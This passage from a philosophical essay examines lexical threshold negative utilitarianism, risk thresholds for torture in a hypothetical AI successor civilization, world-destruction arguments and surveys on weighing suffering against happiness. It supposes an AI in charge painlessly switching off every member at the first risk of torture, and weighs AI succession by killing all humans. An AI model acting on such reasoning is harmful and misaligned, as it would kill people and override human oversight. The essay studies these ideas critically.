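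Bergman defends giving priority to even the tiniest risks of extreme suffering by comparing two packages. The first combines a one-in-10^10 chance of lifelong torture with one certain blissful life. The second combines one actual lifetime of torture with 10^10 blissful lives. He argues that the first is good only if the second is, and he thinks the second is clearly bad, so he rejects both. He admits some discomfort with this, because his brain "really wants to round astronomically unlikely probabilities to zero".

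The argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that a blissful life is worth a one-in-10^10 risk can conclude that the larger package is good too. Bergman has shown that the two judgements must agree, but his argument gives no independent reason to start with the package instead of the risk.

### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

Another answer is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Bergman feels inclined to do. The philosopher Petra Kosonen proposed this to defend the view that enough great lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. Applied to torture, her idea lets each person ignore a tiny risk of it and choose that risk over a dust speck. But somebody choosing for the whole population can't ignore the torture, because someone will almost certainly be tortured. The lottery could then be better for each person and still worse overall, which blocks Thornley's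 argument.

Barrington (2022) proves in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion* that, for any number of people, this combination ranks a gamble that almost certainly puts them all in hell above one that almost certainly puts them all in heaven.

Barrington's proof is about great lives, but we can build a similar case for torture. Suppose we ignore any possible result with a probability below one in a million, and compare two gambles over how a person's life will go:

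| Possible results | Probability | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result | About 0.1% | Misery just short of the threshold | A very good life |
| One result | One in a million | Misery just short of the threshold | Torture just past the threshold |
| A million different results | Just under one in a million each, 99.9% in total | The worst possible torture | Bliss |

Each result in the last row is improbable enough to ignore. In the other two rows, only gamble B includes torture, so gamble A is better under LTNU, even though the results in the last row together give A a 99.9% chance of the worst torture possible.

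The obvious fix is to add up the chances of torture before deciding what to ignore. Barrington grants that looking at the total chance of a great life would avoid the original problem, but doubts that anyone has worked out the details. For founders, the fix also brings back the problem with settlements. Each settlement's total risk of torture could be small enough to ignore even when torture in at least one of them is almost certain.

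Smith describes a similar problem with a pile of 10 million pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. Whether you may ignore the risk of giving a friend a poisoned pill depends on whether you count "a poisoned pill" as one possible result or as ten. If you count every pill separately, you ignore every possible result, including the friend getting a painkiller.

Smith's solution is to ignore a possibility only if it would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need one, but picking a poisoned pill from the pile would not, however many painkillers there are. Dividing a possibility into smaller ones does not make it more abnormal, so the trick with the table no longer works.

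But on Smith's axioms, abnormality does not add up as probability does, and "at least one member has a tortured life" is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal individual case. If founders may ignore the risk to each member, they may therefore ignore the risk to all 10^16 together. But if they know that about 10,000 members will have tortured lives, torture is no longer abnormal in their civilization, and they cannot ignore the risk to at least some members. The same reasoning seems to count against permitting the drive, since everyone knows that some sober drivers in sound cars kill people.

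### Limits on how much small harms can count

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that people who believe in absolute priorities can deal with risk while keeping orthodox expected utility theory. They consider a choice between saving a life and preventing any number of mild headaches. As Smith explains their method, each additional headache counts for less than the one before, so the total badness of headaches never exceeds a fixed limit.

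Suppose the first headache has a badness of 1 and each further one adds half as much as the last, as with the dust specks earlier, so that the total stays below 2. If a death has a badness of 200, no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But a 0.5% chance of a death has an expected badness of 1, so two headaches, at 1½, are worse. Any risk of death above 1% is worse than all possible headaches. The 1% follows from the two values, so we don't need a separate rule about risk. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn also find limits of this kind more promising than treating lives as infinitely important.

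For founders, the limit would have to apply to the total value of very good lives. If that total could never exceed a billion, and a tortured life counted as −10 billion, no number of good lives could make up for the certainty of one victim. But enough good lives could justify any chance of a single victim below 10%. The example civilization would still fail badly, because it is practically certain to have thousands of victims.

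The drawback is the same as with Dagher's ceiling. Smith objects that the method values different people's wellbeing differently, since one person's headache matters less if others already have headaches. It is even harder to accept that one person's splendid life matters less if others already have splendid lives.

### What it would take to have no victims

If each of *N* members independently has a small probability *p* of a tortured life, the chance that nobody has one is about *e*^(−*Np*). For a civilization of 10^16, this gives:

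| Risk to each member | Expected tortured lives | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10^12 | 10,000 | One in 10^4343 |
| One in 10^15 | 10 | One in 22,000 |
| One in 10^16 | 1 | 37% |
| One in 10^17 | 0.1 | 90% |
| One in 10^18 | 0.01 | 99% |

A 99% chance of no tortured lives therefore requires a risk of about one in 10^18 per member, a million times lower than in the example civilization. That is roughly the chance of guessing a randomly chosen second from a span of 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. If the civilization lasted for a hundred generations of the same size, the risk per member would have to be a hundred times lower still.

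No civilization, even one with a single member, could reduce the risk of extreme suffering to exactly zero, as a strict guarantee would require. Anyone who demands a guarantee is therefore either rejecting every possible successor or asking for a high probability that extreme suffering won't occur, in which case they must specify how high.

Observation alone could not show that a civilization had met the 99% standard. Suppose founders watched 10^16 lives and saw no torture. They could be 95% confident only that the risk per life was below about three in 10^16. If the risk were that high, the next 10^16 lives would have a 5% chance of being free of torture. To be equally confident that the risk was below one in 10^18, the founders would have to watch 300 civilizations of that size and see no torture in any of them.

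They would need to rely on understanding how torture could happen and designing against it. In principle, they could reach the target with one extra safeguard. If the example civilization added a check that caught all but one in a million of the cases that would otherwise produce a tortured life, the risk would fall from one in 10^12 to one in 10^18. But this requires the check's failures to be independent of whatever caused the torture. A bug in software that runs both the minds and the check could make the check fail every time.

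### When members share a risk

Shared causes also change how many victims there would be. In each of the following cases, every member has the same one-in-a-trillion risk, and the expected number of tortured lives is 10,000.

| What a single failure affects | Chance of no tortured lives | Number of victims if a failure happens |
|---|---|---|
| One member | One in 10^4343 | One per failure, about 10,000 in total |
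| A group of a million members | 99% | A million |
| The whole civilization | All but one in a trillion | 10^16 |

Founders who wanted the best chance of having no victims would connect everyone to a single system. There would almost certainly be no victims, but if the system failed, everyone would be tortured. Founders who minimized the expected number of tortured lives, as the dictionary-order method recommends, would have no preference among the three designs. Many people would still want to avoid a design that risked the torture of everyone, and neither standard explains why. Anyone setting a limit on risk therefore has to specify whether it applies to the chance of any victims, the expected number of victims or the worst case.

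The founders' analysis is a shared cause too, because a mistake in it could affect every member. Suppose they calculate a risk of one in 10^18, but there is one chance in a thousand that they have made a mistake and the true risk is one in 10^12. The chance of no victims is still almost 99%, but the expected number of tortured lives rises from 0.01 to about 10, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Under LTNU, they should check for such a mistake before trying to reduce the calculated risk further.

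## Whether a threshold implies that all life should end

Every society carries some risk of a tortured life, including an AI civilization whose founders check their work as carefully as they can. If no amount of happiness can make up for one tortured life, it may seem to follow that all life should end. Philosophers call this the world destruction argument, and many think it decisively refutes negative utilitarianism.

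### Smart's ruler

Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer somewhat before dying naturally, so using the weapon is sure to reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is the only aim, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought we would all regard using it as wicked.

By the same reasoning, killing one person painlessly would benefit the victim. Even a somewhat painful killing might, because most people will suffer more from future toothache and illness than from the brief misery of being stabbed in the back. Friends who understood this would have no reason to mourn, and the state could prevent chaos by issuing licenses to kill.

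Popper's other two principles, against intolerance and tyranny, seem to forbid the ruler's act. Smart replied that the case against tyranny is that even a kindly tyranny leads to misery in the long run. That reason does not apply to the "benevolent world-exploder", whose act would leave no one alive to suffer later.

LTNU avoids much of this. It lets happiness outweigh toothache, so a painless murder usually makes things worse by taking away years of good life, and a world whose only suffering was mild should carry on. To get the same conclusion against LTNU, a critic needs a premise about what the future contains:

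1. If life goes on, at least one future life will almost certainly be a tortured one.
2. On LTNU, a future with a tortured life in it is worse than a future in which nobody else comes to exist, however many good lives it also contains.
3. So it would be better if nobody were ever born again.

Mogensen considers this the worst consequence of accepting LTNU. His version of LTNU compares adding people with adding nobody, so the conclusion is strictly about births. But one more step extends it to killing people who are already alive. Suppose that everyone alive has a life worth living, and would still have had one if it ended today. If such lives make the world no worse, a world where everybody dies today is at least as good as one where those people never existed. By LTNU, the world where they never existed is better than the one where they live on and a tortured life follows. So it would be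 better if everybody died today.

### Crisp's asteroid

In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), the philosopher Roger Crisp treats the conclusion that all life should end as possibly true, though philosophers usually present it as obviously false. He imagines that an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth and that you can deflect it. He cites an estimate that a quadrillion (10^15) people are still to come. Then, using a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, he imagines living through every experience that would follow if the asteroid missed, and says he would not be eager to do it. He also thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could counterbalance a single hour of torture by electric shock, in which case the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit.

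Crisp claims only that extinction might be good, and that people should therefore give the question of its value much more attention. In a later paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, he argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism. He also considers sending out machines to eliminate life elsewhere in the universe that involves severe suffering, but he does not endorse the idea.

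Crisp replies to people who find all this absurd that counterintuitive implications alone do not count against a principle. He says critics must also supply general principles that support their reaction, and he thinks the available ones are no more reasonable than the pessimist's. This seems too strict, because his own case for pessimism relies on a reaction to one example, the hour of electric shocks. It is hard to see why that reaction should count without a theory behind it if the horror at extinction does not. He can still make the weaker claim that the two reactions conflict and that the one about extinction doesn't automatically override the other.

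Crisp also mentions some evidence against his view. If advanced civilizations tend to discover the moral truth, and the truth is that life like ours should end, we might expect one of them to have ended it by now. This evidence is weak, because nobody knows whether any such civilization exists within reach of Earth.

### Ranking extinction without recommending it

One of Mogensen's two replies on behalf of LTNU is that Smart was criticizing a theory about what to do, whereas LTNU only ranks outcomes, and only some of them. People may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how good the resulting population would be. Mogensen cites work by Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick on such reasons.

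This fully answers the charge that LTNU requires people to kill, because a ranking of outcomes does not by itself require anyone to act. But it does not answer the other charge, that LTNU is wrong about extinction. Someone who believes that an early, painless end would be best should still be glad to hear of an unstoppable asteroid, even if they also believe that nobody may bring that end about. Most people would find that gladness almost as disturbing as the ruler's weapon. Mogensen expects many readers to go on thinking that LTNU is wrong about extinction, so he then looks for a premise of his proof to give up.

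His other reply does address the ranking. Believers in LTNU could set the threshold at misery so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, which would make the argument's first premise doubtful. Mogensen himself says that such versions might be mere theoretical curiosities, and he seems to be right, given how many people may live in the future. About 10^11 humans have ever been born. Even if we knew that none of them had crossed the threshold, and future lives carried the same risk as past ones, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about three lives in 10^11 would cross it. At that rate, 30,000 out of 10^15 future people would cross it. Even at one in 10^13, about 100 would.

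Uncertainty helps even less under the dictionary-order method for risk, where any chance of a tortured life takes priority over happiness. The low threshold works only with a rule for ignoring small risks, and each such rule has its own problems. The low threshold would also make LTNU much less useful for protecting the members of a successor civilization. Founders could approve a society with thousands of victims of ordinary torture, as long as none suffered badly enough to cross the threshold.

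### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Many critics who use the world destruction argument favor classical utilitarianism, which Knutsson (2019) calls traditional utilitarianism. He argues that this gives them no advantage, because that theory also recommends killing everyone if the future would contain more suffering than happiness, or if the killer can replace the dead with beings who have slightly more wellbeing in total. In Suboptimal Earth, one of his replacement cases, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings, and replace them with genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or "sentient machines". In another, Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world with no suffering and are killed so that even happier beings can replace them.

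In 1984, the philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seemed to permit this sort of replacement. Knutsson finds that the academic literature has hardly mentioned this objection since, while philosophers have kept citing the argument against negative utilitarianism.

AI succession by force is a case of Suboptimal Earth. Suppose that founders can create the example civilization only by killing all 8 billion people now alive, and that a tortured life cancels a million very good ones. If each person killed loses the equivalent of one whole very good life, the killing removes 8 × 10^9 such lives from a total of about 10^16, which is less than a millionth. The 10,000 tortured lives cancel another millionth. Traditional utilitarianism therefore supports the plan unless humanity would otherwise have had a comparably good future. LTNU,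 although it has a reputation for implying that the world should be destroyed, implies that the plan is wrong if humanity's own future would have contained fewer than 10,000 tortured lives.

Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who asks readers to imagine a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Tännsjö thinks humans should step aside for beings who can live far better lives. To Knutsson's knowledge, he has not defended killing anybody for this purpose, and he may have a gradual, peaceful change in mind. But if all that matters is the sum of wellbeing, a peaceful change is better only because it usually produces a larger sum, and violence would be better whenever it produced more.

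Ajantaival (2022), an essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, compares an endless paradise of people who are perfectly content but feel no pleasure with a paradise of intense bliss that ends in hell. Using the example civilization's numbers, the blissful paradise might contain 10^16 very good lives and end with the torture of a billion people. If *d* is a million, the torture subtracts 10^15 and leaves 9 × 10^15. The contented paradise scores zero however long it lasts, so the paradise that ends in hell is better on the total view.

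### Whether the two theories are equally exposed

Even if both theories sometimes favor killing everyone, they may not be equally bad. Knutsson argues that killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when someone puts down a badly injured animal, shoots an attacker or fights a war to prevent more violence. Killing to make room for happier beings can't be justified in this way.

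The examples give him only limited support. Killing the injured animal spares it suffering, and the attacker is the one causing the danger. When someone destroys a whole world, nearly all of the dead are neither victims nor attackers. Ending the example civilization to prevent its torture would mean killing a trillion contented people for every tortured one. Wars also kill bystanders, but few people think a war is justified at anything like that ratio.

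Knutsson also defends the strict negative view by denying that happiness is ever above neutral. In his own best moments, he finds mainly relief, and nothing he would call positive. If he is right, people who die painlessly lose nothing good. Believers in LTNU can't use this defense because they hold that happiness is real and valuable. They think the dead lose a great deal, but that this loss cannot outweigh torture.

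LTNU seems worse off than the strict view Knutsson defends in two further respects. First, it faces both objections. Because it prefers the happier of two futures with equal numbers of tortured lives, it would favor killing the inhabitants of a torture-free paradise and replacing them with happier beings, if neither future carried any risk of torture. Second, it can recommend ending a world that a traditional utilitarian would leave alone. A participant in an online discussion of Knutsson's paper imagines a utopia with a very low risk of extreme suffering, where everybody knows about the risk and wants to go on living. A traditional utilitarian would end it only if something better could replace it, but under LTNU the small risk is enough, at least with the dictionary-order method.

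Knutsson replies to arguments of this kind that nobody has explained how to count the situations in which each theory recommends killing everyone. This is a good reply to the claim that one theory recommends it more often than another, but it does not answer the utopia objection, which is about a theory's verdict in one particular case.

Carl Shulman discussed the replacement argument in another online exchange with Knutsson. Shulman is not a utilitarian, and gives great weight to contractarian ideas, on which morality depends on terms that people with different values could agree to. He thinks a powerful utilitarian would be absurdly overconfident to refuse existing beings even one galaxy out of billions. He also argues that utilitarians do better if they commit in advance to not harming others, because they can then gain from cooperation.

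Knutsson asked about a dictator so powerful that he had no tactical reason to consider anyone else's wishes. Shulman answered that even this dictator might be living in a simulation designed to test his behavior, or might one day meet aliens who cared how he had treated others. Shulman granted that one could specify a case without such possibilities, and that a pure utilitarian in that case would commit atrocities. He saw this as a reason for everyone else to keep pure utilitarians from power. He thought the reason to keep negative utilitarians from power was even stronger, because their theory gives no life intrinsic value, even if the person living it values it, and so differs more from what other people want. Knutsson objected that the ideas about simulations and aliens are speculative, and that new discoveries could overturn them. He still thought negative utilitarianism was no worse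 off than traditional utilitarianism.

Shulman's last point applies to LTNU in a weaker form, because LTNU does value good lives. But compromise is harder to justify under LTNU than under traditional utilitarianism. If a traditional utilitarian gives humanity one galaxy in a billion, the future loses at most about a billionth of its value. A believer in LTNU who makes the same gift accepts every tortured life that the galaxy will ever contain, and no amount of happiness there can make up for them. The deal can still be worth making if the other side agrees to prevent even more torture elsewhere. So believers in LTNU have reasons to cooperate, but those reasons depend more on what they get in return.

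Knutsson's comparison therefore works against people who reject negative utilitarianism because of the world destruction argument and then adopt the total view, but not against people like Shulman, who reject both theories because they think killing people is wrong even when it improves the outcome.

### Why nobody should try

Bergman accepts that his view would favor ending the world in some imaginable cases, but points out that almost anyone's view would do the same. If the only alternative were a thousand people tortured forever with no happiness anywhere, a painless end for everybody would obviously be better. He gives several reasons against trying to end the actual world.

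He is not certain that his view is true, and he may have missed constraints on action. He values cooperation with people who disagree. He also thinks irreversible acts need a higher standard of proof, especially if one person could carry them out alone. If ten people each have the power to end the world, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they should, the chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is about 40%.

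Bergman thinks the most underrated reason not to try to end all life is that nobody can do it. If humans died out, wild animals would remain. If all life on Earth ended, sentient life might evolve again, and there might be other civilizations elsewhere. People who refuse to have children for moral reasons are replaced by other people's children. Knutsson adds that advanced AI could cause human extinction and then spread through space, creating far more sentient beings than it killed. Someone who used AI to try to end suffering might instead create a successor civilization that contains a great deal of it.

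Ajantaival argues that even people who care only about suffering have no special reason to aim for an empty world, since a world of untroubled lives would be just as good. Under LTNU, a torture-free world of happy people is better than an empty one. Ajantaival also doubts that human extinction would reduce suffering overall, because another civilization might use the resources of space more cruelly. A civilization able to prevent all suffering on Earth might also be best placed to prevent it elsewhere. He recommends treating nonviolence as an absolute rule in practice, because violence would damage the cooperation and respect that make the worst futures less likely.

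These are good reasons, and they show that people who hold LTNU need not be dangerous. But none of them shows that a painless end to all sentient life would be worse than its continuation. Bergman himself concedes that if people understood physics well enough to be sure that destroying the universe would reduce extreme suffering overall, a simple reading of his view might imply that they should destroy it.

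Being uncertain about LTNU is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose someone gives LTNU a 1% chance of being true and weighs moral theories by how much is at stake on each. If the priority of torture over happiness carries over into this weighing, LTNU could still decide every choice. Avoiding this requires limiting the influence of unlikely theories, which brings back the difficulties about small risks.

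The practical reasons might also stop applying to a successor civilization. Bergman is right that no one can now end all sentience and prevent it from returning, but a civilization run on shared machinery might be able to end every life within its reach in an instant. If the AI in charge accepted LTNU and cared only about outcomes, and no outside civilization gave it a reason to continue, it might switch everyone off at the first credible risk of torture. Founders who wanted LTNU to guide their design would therefore be unwise to make it the AI's only principle.

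Another reply is that good utilitarians don't calculate before every act, because they do more good by developing firm dispositions, including a refusal to kill. Knutsson rejects this reply for both theories. He argues that dispositions don't change which act is right according to the theory, and that it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances.

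### Declining to create and putting an end to

Smart's ruler is horrifying because he destroys people who have lives, plans and attachments. Founders can decide against building a successor, such as the example civilization, without killing anyone.

This distinction is hard to defend on some theories. Ajantaival defends the view that, if only outcomes and experiences count, letting a world continue is equivalent to creating an identical one at that moment. Anyone who would not create it should therefore be willing to end it, and he suggests that status quo bias explains much of our reluctance to do so. Crisp argues similarly from a case called Something or Nothing, in which you can prevent the existence of a world with billions of excellent lives and billions of excruciating ones. He thinks people who would prevent it may become more willing to let the asteroid hit.

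If the threshold is set by whole lives, ending a civilization is not quite equivalent to never creating it. Some members of an existing civilization may already have had tortured lives, and ending it can only prevent new ones. If the example civilization were in its last generation and all 10,000 victims had already crossed the threshold, ending it early would reduce happiness without reducing the number of tortured lives, so letting it finish would be better even under LTNU. Refusing to create it would have prevented all 10,000 tortured lives. If the threshold is set by intensity, stopping any continuing agony would still take priority.

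Larger differences come from views on which something besides experience matters.

| Moral view | Declining to create the example civilization | Ending it painlessly once it exists |
|---|---|---|
| LTNU, with only outcomes and experiences counting | Required | Required if more tortured lives would follow |
| LTNU, plus an absolute right not to be killed | Permitted, and for the best | Wrong |
| LTNU, plus a duty to preserve valuable things that exist | Permitted, and for the best | Wrong, unless torture overrides the duty |
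| Total view, with *d* at a million | A very great loss | A very great loss, unless something better replaces it |

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding argues that one can regret deaths without regretting that more people are not born. He holds that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, and that losing consciousness is not bad in itself, since it happens every night when we sleep. An uncreated person has no preferences to frustrate or projects to leave unfinished.

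The comparison with sleep is weak, because people who go to sleep expect to wake up. The point about preferences is better, but it works only if a frustrated preference is bad even when nobody notices it, since nobody would experience any frustration if everyone died instantly. Ajantaival (2024) allows for such a view and says that people who hold it can deny that ending a world gives the best outcome, because they can count premature death, frustrated preferences and violated rights as bad in themselves.

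Whether these other evils would be enough depends on their weight. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering*, Vinding notes that LTNU need not make extinction desirable all things considered, and that how extinction happens can matter too. Suppose killing someone against their will is a thousandth as bad as a tortured life. Killing all 10^16 members of the example civilization would then be as bad as 10^13 tortured lives. If each generation had 10,000 victims, the civilization would have to last another billion generations before its torture was worse than the killing. At 70 years per generation, that is 70 billion years, about five times the age of the universe. Someone who accepts LTNU and gives killing even this modest weight can consistently refuse both to create the civilization and to destroy it.

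The asteroid falls between the two cases, because someone who lets it hit kills nobody but still allows existing people to die. A right not to be killed therefore does not settle whether to deflect it. Crisp argues that even people who believe in special duties to friends and family could reasonably let it hit, because they may be required to make some sacrifices to spare strangers terrible harm, and because saving everyone else would benefit them at the expense of the innocent people who would later be tortured. A duty to rescue the billions of people alive now would favor deflecting it. The founders of an existing AI civilization would face a similar choice if a fault were about to shut it down painlessly and they could repair it.

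### Whether humanity passes the same test

On LTNU, human victims count as much as artificial ones. Suppose that 10^15 more people will be born, the estimate that Crisp quotes, and that one in a million has a tortured life. That would be a billion victims, 100,000 times as many as in the example civilization. If the rate fell to one in a trillion, there would still be about 1,000 victims. On LTNU, either future is worse than one in which nobody else is ever born.

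So if the threshold disqualifies AI successors because they would be worse than nothing, it almost certainly disqualifies humanity too. In a choice between the two, the threshold favors the one with fewer victims, which is the AI civilization if humanity would have a billion. Humanity would be preferable if it had 1,000 victims, but only because it would be smaller. To single out AI successors, a critic would have to show that they would produce a greater amount of extreme suffering than humans would, or a worse kind.

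A critic could instead distinguish ending a civilization that exists, like ours, from not creating the successors. But this distinction protects only the people alive now. Future generations don't exist yet, and people could end humanity without killing anyone by having no children, or by having fewer in each generation, as Shiller proposes. Objecting to that requires a reason to keep humanity going for its own sake, such as those Mogensen credits to Scheffler and Frick. The critic would then be using LTNU to reject the example civilization and a separate duty of preservation to keep humanity going, and that duty might also protect the AI civilization once it existed.

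## How far our judgements about extreme suffering can be trusted

A critic who rejects AI successors on LTNU but wants humanity to continue relies on strong reactions against both torture and extinction. Successionists rely on a third reaction, that a trillion splendid lives must count for something. All three are reactions to cases nobody has faced. Psychologists have begun to ask the public about such cases, and the answers depend a great deal on the question.

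### What people say when asked

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, report nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. Three measured how much happiness people think it takes to outweigh suffering. In the first of these three, 474 American participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. For some participants, the happy people in this world constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people constantly felt as if they were being tortured. For others, all 1,000 people divided their time between those two feelings. The participants then gave the percentage of happy people, or of happy time, that would make it better for the world to exist than not. The average was about 75% in both groups.

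The second experiment, with 356 participants, added a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Scores of +1 and −1 stood for feelings only slightly better or worse than neutral. The third experiment, with 278 participants, used only mild feelings. The researchers told participants that the good and bad feelings were exactly equally intense, and that the inhabitants of the imagined world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall.

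| Comparison | Average share who had to be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love against torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness against extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness against extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness against mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness against mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| The same, with intensities explicitly equal | 62% | 1.6 |

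On average, people gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. But in the experiment where happiness and suffering were equally intense, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, much as a classical utilitarian would.

Taken at face value, these answers strongly support the successionist position. The average participant would accept a world where 28% of people suffered extremely if the rest were extremely happy, and in the example civilization only one life in a trillion is tortured.

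Participants probably did not take the scale seriously, though. If mild happiness is worth 1 and extreme suffering −100, then on the total view about 99% of people must be mildly happy for happiness to outweigh suffering. The average participant asked for only 82%, which is more tolerant of extreme suffering than a classical utilitarian would be. When the happiness is extreme and the suffering mild, the total view requires only about 1% of people to be happy, but participants asked for 62% on average. They probably chose percentages that sounded high enough, without working out what the scale implied.

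The wording of the question also affects the answers. In a pilot version, participants were asked how many times more happy people than unhappy people there had to be. Their median answer was 8.5, compared with 3 or 4 for the usual question, although the two questions are equivalent. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports another pilot, in which 172 people considered pushing a button to create a new world and wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Some of that difference may come from reluctance to cause suffering oneself.

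Even the basic result may come from the wording of the questions. The economist and ethicist Stijn Bruers evaluated the study for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. As Reinstein reports, Bruers points out that the experiments tested when people call a world positive, but never when they call it negative. If the same people also wanted 62% to be unhappy before they called a world negative, they would be weighing happiness and suffering equally, with a neutral zone in the middle. A further experiment by Caviola and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked 157 people how adding one person would change a world of a million neutral people, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). An extremely happy person got 5.1 on average and an extremely unhappy one 3.1, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4.

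### How many people would accept no price

Believers in LTNU should have answered 100% in the first experiment, because on their view a single tortured person would make that world worse than nothing. The mean answer was 76%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so at most about a third of participants can have answered 100%.

More people refuse to accept the pain in smaller surveys that ask directly how much pleasure would justify it. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said that no number of people receiving the pleasure would be enough. When all the pleasure went to one other person, the shortest duration anyone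 said would be enough was 800 minutes.

Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept one minute of extreme suffering in return for extra years of happy life. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, about 45% said that no number of years would persuade them. The person who suffers would also get the happiness, so an objection to using some people for others' benefit can't explain the refusals. But the refusals are hard to reconcile with people's willingness to drive, since they accept a small risk of agony for rewards much smaller than an extra year of life.

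For decades, health economists have used the public's judgements to score states of health on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Some states, such as extreme pain combined with confinement to bed, score below 0. In one method, people say how many years of full health would have to follow a period in the bad state for the two together to be as good as dying at once. Someone who needs eight good years to make up for two bad ones scores the bad state at −4. This person judges the state worse than death but still thinks enough good years can make up for it. Someone who thinks no number of good years would be enough cannot give a score, and the usual practice of rescaling negative scores so that none falls below −1 hides how extreme some answers are.

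None of these questions closely matches the founders' choice. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* suggests a closer one: if 100 other humans in a utopia's world suffered extremely, how many people would the utopia need before you wanted to create it? Anyone who answers with a number below 10^14 should approve of the example civilization if they apply the same ratio to it. According to the post, answers would depend on the exact wording and on whether the same person experienced both the suffering and the happiness.

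### What a majority could show

*The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, acknowledges that moral conclusions cannot be deduced from survey findings. The findings can still contribute to reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. *Does suffering suffice?*, a study of opinions about just punishment, argues that ordinary people's considered judgements should initially be given the same weight as philosophers', because there is evidence that philosophers' intuitions about justice are not systematically better.

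But the judgements have to be carefully thought through, and many survey answers are not. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare a world of 1,000 people at −100 with one that adds another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants preferred the second world, which has twice as many people in torment but a slightly better average. Asking participants to reflect reduced this habit of judging by averages when the people described were happy, but not significantly when they were unhappy. The preference is inconsistent with both LTNU and the total view. Someone with the same habit might approve of the example civilization because one in a trillion sounds negligible, without thinking about the 10,000 victims.

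In the reviews that Reinstein summarizes, a second evaluator objected that an average can also describe a view that nobody holds. If half of the participants said 51% and half said 99%, the mean would be 75%. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* nevertheless applies the surveyed asymmetry to life evaluations from the World Happiness Report and concludes that the world's total is negative. That conclusion relies heavily on a weight that ranges from 1.5 to 100 depending on how researchers ask the question.

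Surveys can test philosophers' claims about what everyone finds obvious, but they don't show which view is right. Many respondents would let happiness outweigh torture, while a sizeable minority, at least when asked about themselves, would not. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which cites these surveys in its reply to Gustafsson, concedes that most people could be wrong about what is good for them or about how the experiences they choose would feel.

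### Numbers too large to feel

One reason to distrust the refusals is that people respond poorly to large numbers. In a well-known study, people would pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds when they considered each number separately. Psychologists call this scope neglect. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it discredits the intuition about torture and dust specks. A billion years of torture feels hardly worse than a million, although it is a thousand times as long. So our feeling that a vast number of specks is still trivial is weak evidence that it is.

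Vinding (2022) replies in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that people who can't imagine a vast number of specks may be equally unable to imagine how bad torture is, a mistake called "intensity neglect". If so, we underrate both sides and can't tell which mistake is larger. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that scope neglect settles the matter. However, scope neglect is easier to correct. We know that 200,000 birds are a hundred times as many as 2,000, however similar they feel, but we have no such independent measure of how much worse torture is than a speck.

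Scope neglect can also distort reactions to the example civilization. If the strength of a reaction depended on the number of zeros, 10^16 happy lives would seem four times as important as 10,000 tortured ones, even though there are a trillion times as many. Somebody who thinks a tortured life cancels a million good ones might then recoil from a civilization that is good on balance by their own standards. Believers in LTNU don't make this mistake, but Tsai suspected that they came to their view by imagining large amounts of happiness and finding each of them too little. If so, scope neglect weakens their evidence.

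People neglect some large numbers more than others. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but on average they preferred a billion to 10 billion. Their median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million. With unhappy people, they always preferred the smaller population, and the preference grew stronger as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that the public cares more about preventing huge miserable populations than about creating huge happy ones, and expects the difference to grow at astronomical scales.

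A simpler explanation is that participants disliked crowded worlds in general. That would weaken their preference for more happy people and strengthen their preference for fewer unhappy ones, which matches the results. The researchers told participants that resources and overpopulation would not be a problem, but several participants' comments suggest they found this hard to accept. The experiment's largest population was also only a millionth the size of the example civilization.

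### What evolution would explain

An animal can lose all its future offspring in the few seconds it takes a predator to kill it, but it can't gain nearly as much in a few seconds of eating or mating. Caviola and colleagues suggest that evolution may therefore have favored minds that put avoiding suffering ahead of pursuing happiness. If so, the conviction that torture matters more than any joy might reflect the dangers our ancestors faced, in which case it would be poor evidence about morality.

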